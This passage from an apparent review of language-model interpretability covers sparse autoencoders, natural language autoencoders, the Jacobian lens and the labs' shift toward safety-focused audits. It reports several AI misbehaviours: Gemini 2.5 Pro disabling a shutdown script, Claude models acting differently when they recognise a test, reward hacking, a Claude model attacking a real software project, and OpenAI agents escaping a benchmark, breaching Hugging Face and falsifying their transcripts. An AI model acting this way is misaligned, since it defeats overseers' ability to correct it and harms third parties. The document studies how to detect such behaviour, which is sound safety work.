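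A month later, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues largely solved the problem of dead features in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens and the TopK rule, and only 7% of its features were dead. Most of the improvement came from starting each feature with matching encoder and decoder vectors, and from adding a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct whatever the live ones miss. Without such measures, up to 90% of features died in their tests.

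Both teams found that the loss falls roughly as a power law as training compute increases, so researchers can use smaller runs to choose the settings for a large one. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to finish training grew roughly as the number of features to the power 0.65. Compute per token also grows in proportion to the number of features, so doubling the features takes about $2^{1.65}$, or 3.1, times as much compute. Gao and colleagues expect this trend to break down eventually, because each feature would have fewer tokens to learn from.

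Each of the two projects studied only one layer of its model. Templeton and colleagues write that their set of features is incomplete and that they lack rigorous ways to test whether it captures what the model computes.

### Covering every layer

In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) addressed the first of these gaps for smaller models by training SAEs and transcoders on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which have from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the collection that December, presenting it as a way to study jailbreaks and cases where a model's stated reasoning does not match its internal state.

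Tools that need more compute are available for fewer layers or fewer models. Every layer has SAEs with about 16,000 and 256,000 features, but SAEs with a million features exist only for the residual stream at four selected layers of each model. Cross-layer transcoders exist only for the 270-million- and 1-billion-parameter models. The larger models instead have crosscoders, a related design that here spans those four layers.

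Much of the difficulty comes from training across layers, because the parameters and arithmetic needed in a simple implementation both grow with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues reduced the growth in arithmetic to roughly linear by computing only with active features, and they split the parameters across many chips. They also initialized the multi-layer tools from trained single-layer SAEs. At first this filled the tools with near-copies of the same feature from different layers, so they added a step to avoid choosing features too similar to those from earlier layers.

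The collection also includes SAEs trained with different random seeds at the four selected layers, for one combination of size and sparsity. Outside researchers can therefore check how stable SAEs are across seeds in a 27-billion-parameter model without training any themselves.

### The error that more features do not remove

An SAE never reconstructs a model's activations perfectly. Gao and colleagues measured the effect of this error by replacing GPT-4's activations at one layer with the output of their 16-million-feature SAE. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

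The same SAE scores 98.2% on a more common measure, which makes it look almost perfect. This measure compares how much the model's prediction loss increases with the SAE and how much it increases when the activations are set to zero. Suppose the loss is normally 2, but is 2.18 with the SAE and 12 with the activations set to zero. The SAE avoids 9.82 of the 10-point increase, or 98.2%. Setting the residual stream to zero increases the loss so much that even a poor SAE scores well.

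To see whether larger SAEs would close the gap, Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the error of SAEs with $n$ features in total and $k$ active at a time:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26 \ln k - 0.017 \ln n - 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k}$$

Here $L$ is the share of the variance left unexplained. The first term shrinks as features are added, but the second does not depend on $n$ at all. The formula gives these errors:

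| Features | 32 active | 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 1 million | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16.8 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.18 |

With 16.8 million features, 32 of them active at a time, two thirds of the remaining error does not shrink as features are added. Halving the other third would take about 70 times as many features.

Gao and colleagues did not initially expect an error that never disappears. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise, that a sum of a few directions cannot capture efficiently. But the constant is only a property of the fitted curve. They point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving each possible activation its own direction, although this would explain nothing. The formula is therefore best read as describing SAEs near the sizes they trained.

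Allowing more active features reduces both parts of the error, but in GPT-2 it also made the features less stable across seeds.

With 32 features active at a time, the larger language models in a series with the same design as GPT-4 needed more total features to reach the same error, and adding features reduced the error more slowly.

The same reconstruction error can also harm a model more in some places than in others. McDougall and colleagues found that SAEs on the residual stream harmed the model's predictions more than SAEs on MLP or attention outputs, even though the unexplained variance was similar. Replacing several layers at once adds further error, which is why attribution graphs need error terms.

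### Why rare concepts need large dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues report that the rarer a concept is, the larger a dictionary must be before the concept has its own feature. This may be because the training loss is an average over tokens, so a feature reduces it in proportion to how often the feature is useful.

Suppose one concept occurs once in every 1,000 tokens and another once in every 10 million, and a feature for either would reduce the error by the same amount each time its concept occurs. The common concept's feature would then reduce the average loss 10,000 times as much. Even splitting the common concept into finer variants could reduce the loss more than learning the rare one. If the split gained only 1% as much as the original feature, it would still reduce the loss 100 times as much as the rare concept's feature.

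Many kinds of data have a long tail of rare items. The thousandth most common word, for example, is about a thousand times rarer than the most common one. If concepts follow the same pattern, capturing concepts that are ten times rarer takes about ten times as many features.

Rare concepts also need a lot of training data. In the 40 billion tokens used to train the GPT-4 SAE, a concept that occurs once per million tokens appears 40,000 times, but one that occurs once per billion appears only 40 times. The test for dead features can also count rare features as dead. A feature that is active on one token in 100 million would show no activity in about 90% of samples of 10 million tokens. This probably explains only part of the 65% of features counted as dead for Claude 3 Sonnet, since better training greatly reduced the share of dead features for GPT-4.

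Failing to find a feature for a rare concept is weak evidence that the model does not represent the concept. McDougall and colleagues list measuring what SAEs miss, and how much it matters, as an open problem.

### Labelling and checking millions of features

Spending one minute on each feature in the GPT-4 SAE would take a person about 130 years of full-time work, so researchers have to use language models to write and check labels. But a check that reads 2,500 tokens per feature would still process 40 billion tokens in total, as many as the SAE was trained on.

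Checks that take less compute can also miss labels that are too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The label "stop" covers every case in which the feature is active, so it scores well on a test that mostly measures such coverage. But the label also covers many cases in which the feature is inactive, and finding those takes much more compute. The team expects the problem to get worse in larger SAEs, whose features are rarer and more specific.

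One method that takes less compute describes each feature as a set of short word patterns. For one feature, 97% of the patterns' predictions of activity were right, but they found only 56% of the active cases. For another, 6% of the predictions were right and the patterns found 5% of the active cases. Patterns this simple cannot describe an abstract concept, so a low score may come from the method's limits rather than from the feature.

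McDougall and colleagues found that rarer features in Gemma 3 1B had slightly better labels. In their test, a model writes a label from examples and must then distinguish texts that activate the feature from texts that do not. A label as broad as "stop" could pass if most of the inactive texts are unrelated to the feature, so this result does not contradict the concern about broad labels.

Labels can also mislead when they describe only a feature's strongest activations. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that the feature named after the Golden Gate Bridge usually activates on text unrelated to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well examples matched each label, from 0 to 3, but they chose features with simple meanings for this test and did not present them as typical.

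### Models that switch between experts

Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design like Mixtral's, in which a router picks a few of each layer's MLP blocks (experts) to process each token. This reduces computation when the model runs but gives researchers more components to study. If Chinchilla had 128 experts in each layer instead of one MLP block, it would have about 195 million edges instead of 40 million.

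The router also makes gradient estimates less reliable. Suppose it scores expert A at 2.0 and expert B at 1.9, and sends the token only to the higher-scoring expert. A patch that lowers A's score by 0.2 switches the token to B. But the gradient from the original run describes small changes while A is in use, so it contains no information about what B would compute. Exact patching would capture the switch, but its result would combine the effect of changing the information passed on with the effect of changing the expert.

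The large studies above offer little guidance about this design, because Chinchilla and Gemma 3 do not use it, and OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the architectures of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet.

### Long reasoning and behaviour spread over many tokens

Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they answer. At one attribution graph per token, 10,000 tokens of reasoning would require 10,000 graphs. If each graph had 200 nodes, a researcher would have to interpret 2 million nodes and work out how the graphs fit together. Attention also becomes harder to trace, because the number of pairs of positions a head can connect, including pairs of a position with itself, rises from 136 in a 16-token prompt to about 50 million in a 10,000-token one.

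Patching compares runs position by position, but once a patch changes one word of the output, the model reads that word and may continue differently. The 500th token of one run may then have no counterpart in the other. Researchers can force both runs to use the same text, but then they cannot measure effects that depend on what the model writes.

The large SAE projects were not designed for long texts. Gao and colleagues used 64-token passages in all their experiments, so their SAEs never learned from activations that followed a long argument. McDougall and colleagues came closer to real use by adapting their SAEs to chat models, with training data from the models' own replies. Their open problems include how models use written reasoning and what changes when that reasoning does not reflect how the model reached its answer.

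### Whether results become less stable with size

Méloux and colleagues found that circuits varied more in Llama-3.2-1B than in GPT-2 small, and they conclude that reliable circuits are significantly harder to identify in more capable models. Their bootstrap results for IOI support this, but nearly all of the gap between GPT-2 small and the base Llama model disappeared when they used fresh datasets.

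The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of size, because GPT-2 and Llama differ in architecture, training data and vocabulary. The two Llama models are versions of the same network, so the study compares only two sizes.

Even if the trend is real, it was measured in models far smaller than current frontier models. Llama-3.2-1B is about ten times as large as GPT-2 small, while Llama 3.1 405B is more than 300 times as large as Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks are also short and simple, and the authors acknowledge that instability may look different in open-ended reasoning.

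Some evidence suggests that interpretation does not always become harder with size. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that models of different sizes, up to 2.8 billion parameters, use similar algorithms and kinds of components, even when different heads carry out the algorithms. Planning also became easier to detect in larger Qwen3 models. So a mechanism can become clearer with size even as the exact list of edges becomes less repeatable.

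### Models designed to be interpretable

Another approach is to build the explanation into the model during training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs did this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), and they argue that interpretability improves with scale. Their largest model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and generates text by filling in masked tokens one block at a time.

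The team first labelled over a trillion tokens of text with a list of more than 33,000 concepts. They then placed a concept module between the last layer of the transformer and the output. The module rewrites the final activation as a sum of three parts:

$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\hat{k}$ is a combination of directions for the named concepts, $\hat{u}$ is a combination of directions the model learns without names, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. The last step to the logits is linear, so each logit is exactly the sum of the contributions from the three parts.

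To measure the module's effect on performance, they trained ordinary models and models with the module across a thousandfold range of compute. The module changed the scaling curves by a small amount that did not grow with scale. It made up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% in Steerling-8B. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. This is encouraging, but those models also differ in data and training methods, so the comparison does not isolate the module's effect at full size.

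The team tracked four measures of interpretability, all of which improved with compute in the smaller models. Concept loss measures errors in detecting the named concepts. Independence loss measures the overlap between the named and unnamed parts. Concept contribution is the share of the output that comes from those two parts instead of the remainder. Alignment is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the words a concept promotes match its name. The team used the smaller models to predict the results for Steerling-8B, once from total compute and once from parameters and training tokens.

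| Measure | Better | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | Higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Alignment | Higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

The independence loss was better than the first prediction but two and a half times as high as the second, which came from the method that fitted the smaller models better. Madsen and colleagues describe the loss as better than predicted, but this is true only of the first prediction.

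The full-size training run also had problems that the small tests had not revealed. In the final third of the first 1.2 trillion tokens, the independence loss rose sharply, peaking at about 2.7. The team attributes this to two training schedules that masked more of the input and relied more on the model's own concept predictions. They then trained the model on another 150 billion tokens, partly to fix this, and the 1.55 in the table is from after that training.

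Steering was another weakness. On a checkpoint from late in the first stage, the team tried to make the model write about 72 randomly chosen concepts by adding each concept's direction to its activations. A language model rated how strongly the concept appeared and how good the text was, both from 0 to 2. Steering scored 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for quality, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59. About a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength. The team attributes this to the model never having encountered this kind of intervention in training, so they added a steering phase to the later stage.

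The four measures also cover only part of the model. Concept contribution includes the unnamed directions, so a value of 0.876 does not mean that named concepts account for 88% of the output. The module explains only the last step, from the final activation to the logits. The layers before it are still an ordinary transformer, so researchers still need patching, circuits or SAEs to find out how Steerling-8B arrived at a concept.

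## How the methods have matured and what laboratories use them for

Interpretability research on language models has gone through roughly five overlapping stages since 2021, and researchers still use methods from all of them.

| Stage | Landmark | What became routine | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis by hand, 2021–22 | The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small | Patching heads and reading attention patterns | Accounting for MLP blocks and backup heads |
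| Automated discovery, 2023 | ACDC | Scoring every edge in a model | Getting the same edges under other settings |
| Sparse autoencoders, 2023–24 | Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* | Training SAEs and labelling their features | Finding the same features with a new seed |
| Production models, 2024–25 | Attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku | Finding and steering features in commercial models | Explaining an arbitrary prompt |
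| Benchmarks and statistical criticism, 2025–26 | MIB | Comparing methods on shared tasks | Reporting variation and random controls |

At each stage, researchers automated how they produced explanations before they automated how they checked them. Since 2025, several teams have asked whether the explanations are useful and compared them with simpler tools.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

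Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, hoping they would give a readable description of any activation. In March 2025 it published disappointing results. On one task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, classifiers built on a few SAE features generally did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the activations. The team had expected the SAE classifiers to cope better with unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Looking back in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report similarly poor results on unlearning, the removal of selected knowledge from a model.

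Two benchmarks from the same year gave similar evidence of the practical limits of SAEs. AxBench compared methods for steering two Gemma 2 models and detecting concepts in their activations. Prompting steered best, followed by fine-tuning. For detection, the best methods included difference in means, which subtracts the average activation on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it. SAEs were not competitive on either task. SAEBench scored more than 200 SAEs on eight measures and found that better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably lead to better results on practical tasks.

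Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a test of how well methods can control the language in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers. The score reflects both the language and the relevance of the answer. Difference in means scored 84.5 when applied to the residual stream but only 42.3 when applied to SAE features. The two versions were applied at different layers, 20 and 25, so the SAE may not be the only cause of the difference.

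The choice of baseline also explains some of the disagreement between studies. In one study, SAE-based classifiers did better than baseline classifiers trained on the model's activation at the last token. In another, the advantage shrank once the baseline classifiers could also combine activations from the whole text.

Steering experiments have a further complication. If a researcher replaces an activation with the SAE's edited reconstruction, the model also loses whatever the SAE failed to capture. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the change to the original activation:

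$$h' = h + D(z' - z)$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $D$ holds the feature directions, and $z$ and $z'$ are the feature strengths before and after the edit. This separates the effect of the edit from the reconstruction error, although the edited activation $h'$ may still be unlike any the model normally produces.

Some later results are more favourable. In 2025, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov found that many features used for steering respond to a concept in the input but have little effect on the output. Selecting features by their effect on the output improved steering two- to threefold and made SAEs competitive with supervised methods. SAEs can also reveal things that nobody thought to look for, an advantage these comparisons do not measure. Nanda and colleagues credit them with revealing that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or place, and with helping to extract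 a model's hidden goal. They conclude that SAEs are useful for discovery, but that a researcher who already knows what to study should build a dataset for it instead.

In the June 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson presented a version of the SAE that averages over turns of a conversation instead of treating each token separately.

### Google DeepMind's turn to pragmatic interpretability

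In December 2025, the DeepMind team announced that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering and would work on problems more directly relevant to the safety of future AI systems. Nanda and colleagues say the main reasons were that newer models show behaviour worth studying, such as acting differently when tested, and that progress in ambitious reverse engineering had been disappointing. The obstacles they list include superposition, self-repair, and SAE errors that show "no signs of going away". They also expect models that call tools and act over many steps to be much harder to reverse engineer.

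Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour 0% of the time on Anthropic's existing alignment tests. This result was suspicious because the model had become better at recognising tests and choosing the most ethical action in them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the activations associated with this recognition and subtracted it while the model ran. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best version of the direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did not improve on it.

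The team proposes measuring progress with proxy tasks. A researcher first chooses an important intermediate goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently under test, and then picks a task on a current model that gives objective feedback on progress toward that goal. One example of a proxy task is to give a model a hidden goal and see whether investigators who don't know the goal can find it. The team recommends starting with the simplest method that might work and, for open-ended projects, exploring for about two weeks before looking for a task that would confirm the finding.

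Sometimes the simplest method does not involve the model's internals. The team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. They read its written reasoning, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

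Proxy tasks can also mislead. A lie detector that catches only explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. Nanda and colleagues recommend regularly checking whether success on the proxy task still means progress towards the goal.

### Objections from researchers with larger ambitions

In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic argued that important discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that requiring a payoff within ten years could rule out the research that matters most. The critic said that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from incremental work. The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs, though its members disagree about how much of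 it to do. The team wants some of the field to continue with it but thinks too many researchers already prefer it.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, raises a different concern. Methods that examine a model's internals require more resources than methods that use only its inputs and outputs. If researchers judge both by the same performance test, they will keep the methods that beat the baseline, whether or not those methods help anyone understand the model. The concern is fair for proxy tasks that reward only control, but it applies less to the hidden-goal task, where investigators have to work out what the model has learned.

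A more optimistic group thinks full understanding is closer than it seemed. Cammarata (2026), a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread the early evidence for superposition. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data.

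Cammarata also made preliminary estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B had one main function, 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood. An OpenAI project in 2023 had found only 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Many of the apparently unrelated functions are extensions of one another. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

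The two percentages come from different models, tools and definitions, so the tools and definitions may account for much of the difference. Cammarata acknowledges that the share depends on how strong an activation must be to count and how broadly "one thing" is defined. Knowing what activates a neuron also does not explain how thousands of neurons together produce an answer.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), the product of an Anthropic fellowship, provides some support from another organisation. Shone and Dunlap tested single neurons in open models. The neurons usually detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with them worked about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Plain neurons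 had also done better than SAE features at locating variables in the MIB benchmark.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replies that researchers wanted interpretability so they could explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour, including on inputs unlike the training data. Neurons that look simple on ordinary text may not look simple on such inputs. testingthewaters also notes that nobody outside the laboratories can check whether the results hold for their private architectures. The Goodfire research has nonetheless attracted commercial interest. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire.

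### Translating activations into text

Lists of features take a lot of work to read. Some newer methods instead train a language model to describe an activation in ordinary sentences. An earlier approach, *LatentQA*, trained a model to answer questions about activations, using a dataset of activations paired with questions and answers. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, need no such answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe two modules that both start as copies of the model under study:

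1. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces an activation.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the two together so that the second activation resembles the first.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) writes the objective as

$$\max_{\text{AV},\,\text{AR}}\ \cos\big(\text{AR}(\text{AV}(h)),\, h\big)$$

where $h$ is the original activation, AV is the verbalizer and AR is the reconstructor. In tests on three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative during training. They mentioned, for example, a user's occupation when it could be inferred from the conversation.

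This objective doesn't require descriptions to be true. Suppose the verbalizer writes "the user is a nurse" whenever the user is a teacher, and the reconstructor learns to turn that sentence back into the activation for a teacher. The reconstruction would be accurate even though the description is false. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. They compare the problem to written reasoning that does not reflect how a model reached its answer.

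The reconstruction score can also miss important differences between descriptions. Suppose one description fits activations of −1 and 1, each half the time, while another fits 0 three quarters of the time and −2 and 2 an eighth of the time each. In both cases the best single guess is 0, with an average squared error of 1, so training would reward the two descriptions equally. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) address this by modelling the whole range of activations that fit a description.

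Their study is also the best outside evidence on whether the method works in other models. The team, based mainly at Swiss universities, tested it on models from the Qwen, Gemma and Apertus families. Ordinary reconstruction training made the explanations more useful, as Anthropic had found, but it also increased confabulation (claims that the context does not support) and writing defects. The new training signal kept the gains and limited both increases.

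Longer training does not reliably help. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether explanations reveal what a model knows but has not stated, whether a hint misled it, and whether it silently made something up. All the scores improved early in training, but some later fell. They also extended the method to use activations from several layers and positions, handle long transcripts better and make fewer false claims. Mossing also co-wrote the original paper, so the test is not fully independent.

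Each verbalizer is trained on the activations of one model, but auditors often receive a fine-tuned copy of that model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested twelve fine-tuned models, made by training each of four base models to hint at one of three secret words without ever saying it. The original verbalizers named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions in these models. They could not have copied the word from the model's output, but they might have inferred it from the hints. This is a case of the text inversion problem, in which a verbalizer infers its answer from the surrounding text and uses little information from the activation. A useful control would be to give a language model the same text without the activations and measure how often it names the word.

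Anthropic released its training code, along with trained NLAs for several open models, so outsiders can repeat much of this work. They cannot repeat the results for Claude because its weights are private.

### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic introduced another method in July 2026, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, which produces a list of words instead of sentences. Bergmann (2026), in *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI*, explains that it estimates which words an intermediate activation makes the model more likely to produce. A Jacobian is a table of gradients, and here it records how each number in the activation affects the logit of each token. Leaving out some details, the method averages this table over many positions in a large body of text and multiplies it by the activation:

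$$\text{word scores} = \bar{J}_\ell\, h_\ell, \qquad \bar{J}_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\partial\, \text{logits}}{\partial h_\ell^{(i)}}$$

Suppose an activation consists of the numbers 2 and 1. If raising the first number by 1 adds 3 to the logit of "Texas" on average, and raising the second by 1 subtracts 1, then "Texas" scores 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5. The highest-scoring words can include an intermediate step that the model never outputs, such as the state in the Dallas example. Concepts that have no single word are harder to detect this way.

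The simple average is a weakness because some positions have extremely noisy gradients. If nine positions give a gradient of 1 and the tenth gives −20, the average is −1.1, which has the wrong sign. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented a refinement, the J++ lens, in the October 2026 *Circuits Updates*. It sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each, and learns how much weight to give each cluster. In practice, this mostly discards the clusters that produce poor readouts. The J++ lens also filters out spurious words. Following the R-lens, another 2026 refinement, it replaces ordinary gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation, as RelP does for circuits.

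In the team's tests, the J++ lens revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey ask readers to treat these early results like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting. They released their code, their lenses and a demonstration on the open model Qwen3.6-27B. Shone and Dunlap used J-lens readouts to help choose neurons, which shows that the lens is practical in open models but does not test its accuracy. Both projects were part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, so neither counts as an outside replication.

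### Anthropic's change of priorities

A year after DeepMind, Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar announcement. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus on fully explaining models by breaking them into interpretable components, but now focuses on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason is that reading a model's output and written reasoning may become a less effective way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another is that AI systems have attacked real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators need to know what led a model to do this. The team also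 wants to predict how training will affect a model's alignment.

Lindsey writes that the concern about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy direct monitoring of a model's activations. The team is also continuing some basic research on how models reason and generalise.

The two teams work somewhat differently. Nanda and colleagues report that Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for confirming a result at the end of a project but not very helpful during the research, when he prefers to explore a behaviour freely. They consider his team unusually successful at this kind of exploration.

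### Audits and incident investigations

Anthropic used NLAs in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The explanations revealed cases where the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, though the model did not say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other interpretability techniques and by changing the prompts. The prompt changes are especially useful because they do not depend on the verbalizer being right. However, all the checks came from Anthropic, which built both the model and the tool.

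The audit of Sonnet 4.5 is harder to check. Misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to 8%, which could be because the intervention stopped the model from recognising tests or because it damaged the model. Nanda and colleagues describe ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty of this kind of work. Subtracting unrelated directions of the same size would be one basic control.

Models with deliberately planted faults allow a cleaner test, because the researchers know the right answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents to investigate a model trained to misbehave. Agents with NLAs did better than those with baseline tools, and could succeed even without the model's training data. Shone and Dunlap used neurons to examine models that had supposedly unlearned dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing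 it, which a purely behavioural test could easily miss.

Probes take less compute for continuous monitoring. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. The company built probes that detect this signal in real time. Such probes do not require explaining how the model produces the signal.

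Anthropic's interpretability team also took part in investigations of the cybersecurity incidents of 2026, including one in which a Claude model attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. But interpretability is not yet a standard part of such investigations. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a cybersecurity benchmark and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) found that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" appear in neither the 91-page report by the evaluation group METR nor OpenAI's own 51-page report.

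Investigators from METR and Redwood Research worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of those it evaluated. METR also could not query the main model involved. Access to the activations might therefore have helped, but a simpler safeguard might have prevented the breach. OpenAI says its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day earlier if it had been running.

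### How mature each use is

Locating components is the most mature use. Standard libraries make it routine, and it has worked on a narrow task in a model as large as Chinchilla. The same methods are much less dependable for ranking weak components or ruling a component out.

Feature descriptions can suggest what to investigate, but each needs a separate test before anyone relies on it. NLAs and better neuron descriptions have made describing features faster, but they have also made errors harder to notice, because a false explanation in fluent English looks much like a true one.

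Methods for explaining whole behaviours remain immature. Attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for only a minority of prompts, and both large industrial teams have since shifted their main effort to other work. The neuron results could change this outlook if other groups confirm them and can connect the neurons into working explanations.

Interpretability methods can already support safety decisions in practice, though this use is at an early stage. Laboratories use evidence from a model's internals in audits, and it is most persuasive when a behavioural test confirms it. A warning from one of these tools can justify further tests or a delayed release, because a false alarm mostly wastes time. The absence of a warning is much weaker evidence that a model is safe, since a tool that missed the relevant feature would also give no warning.
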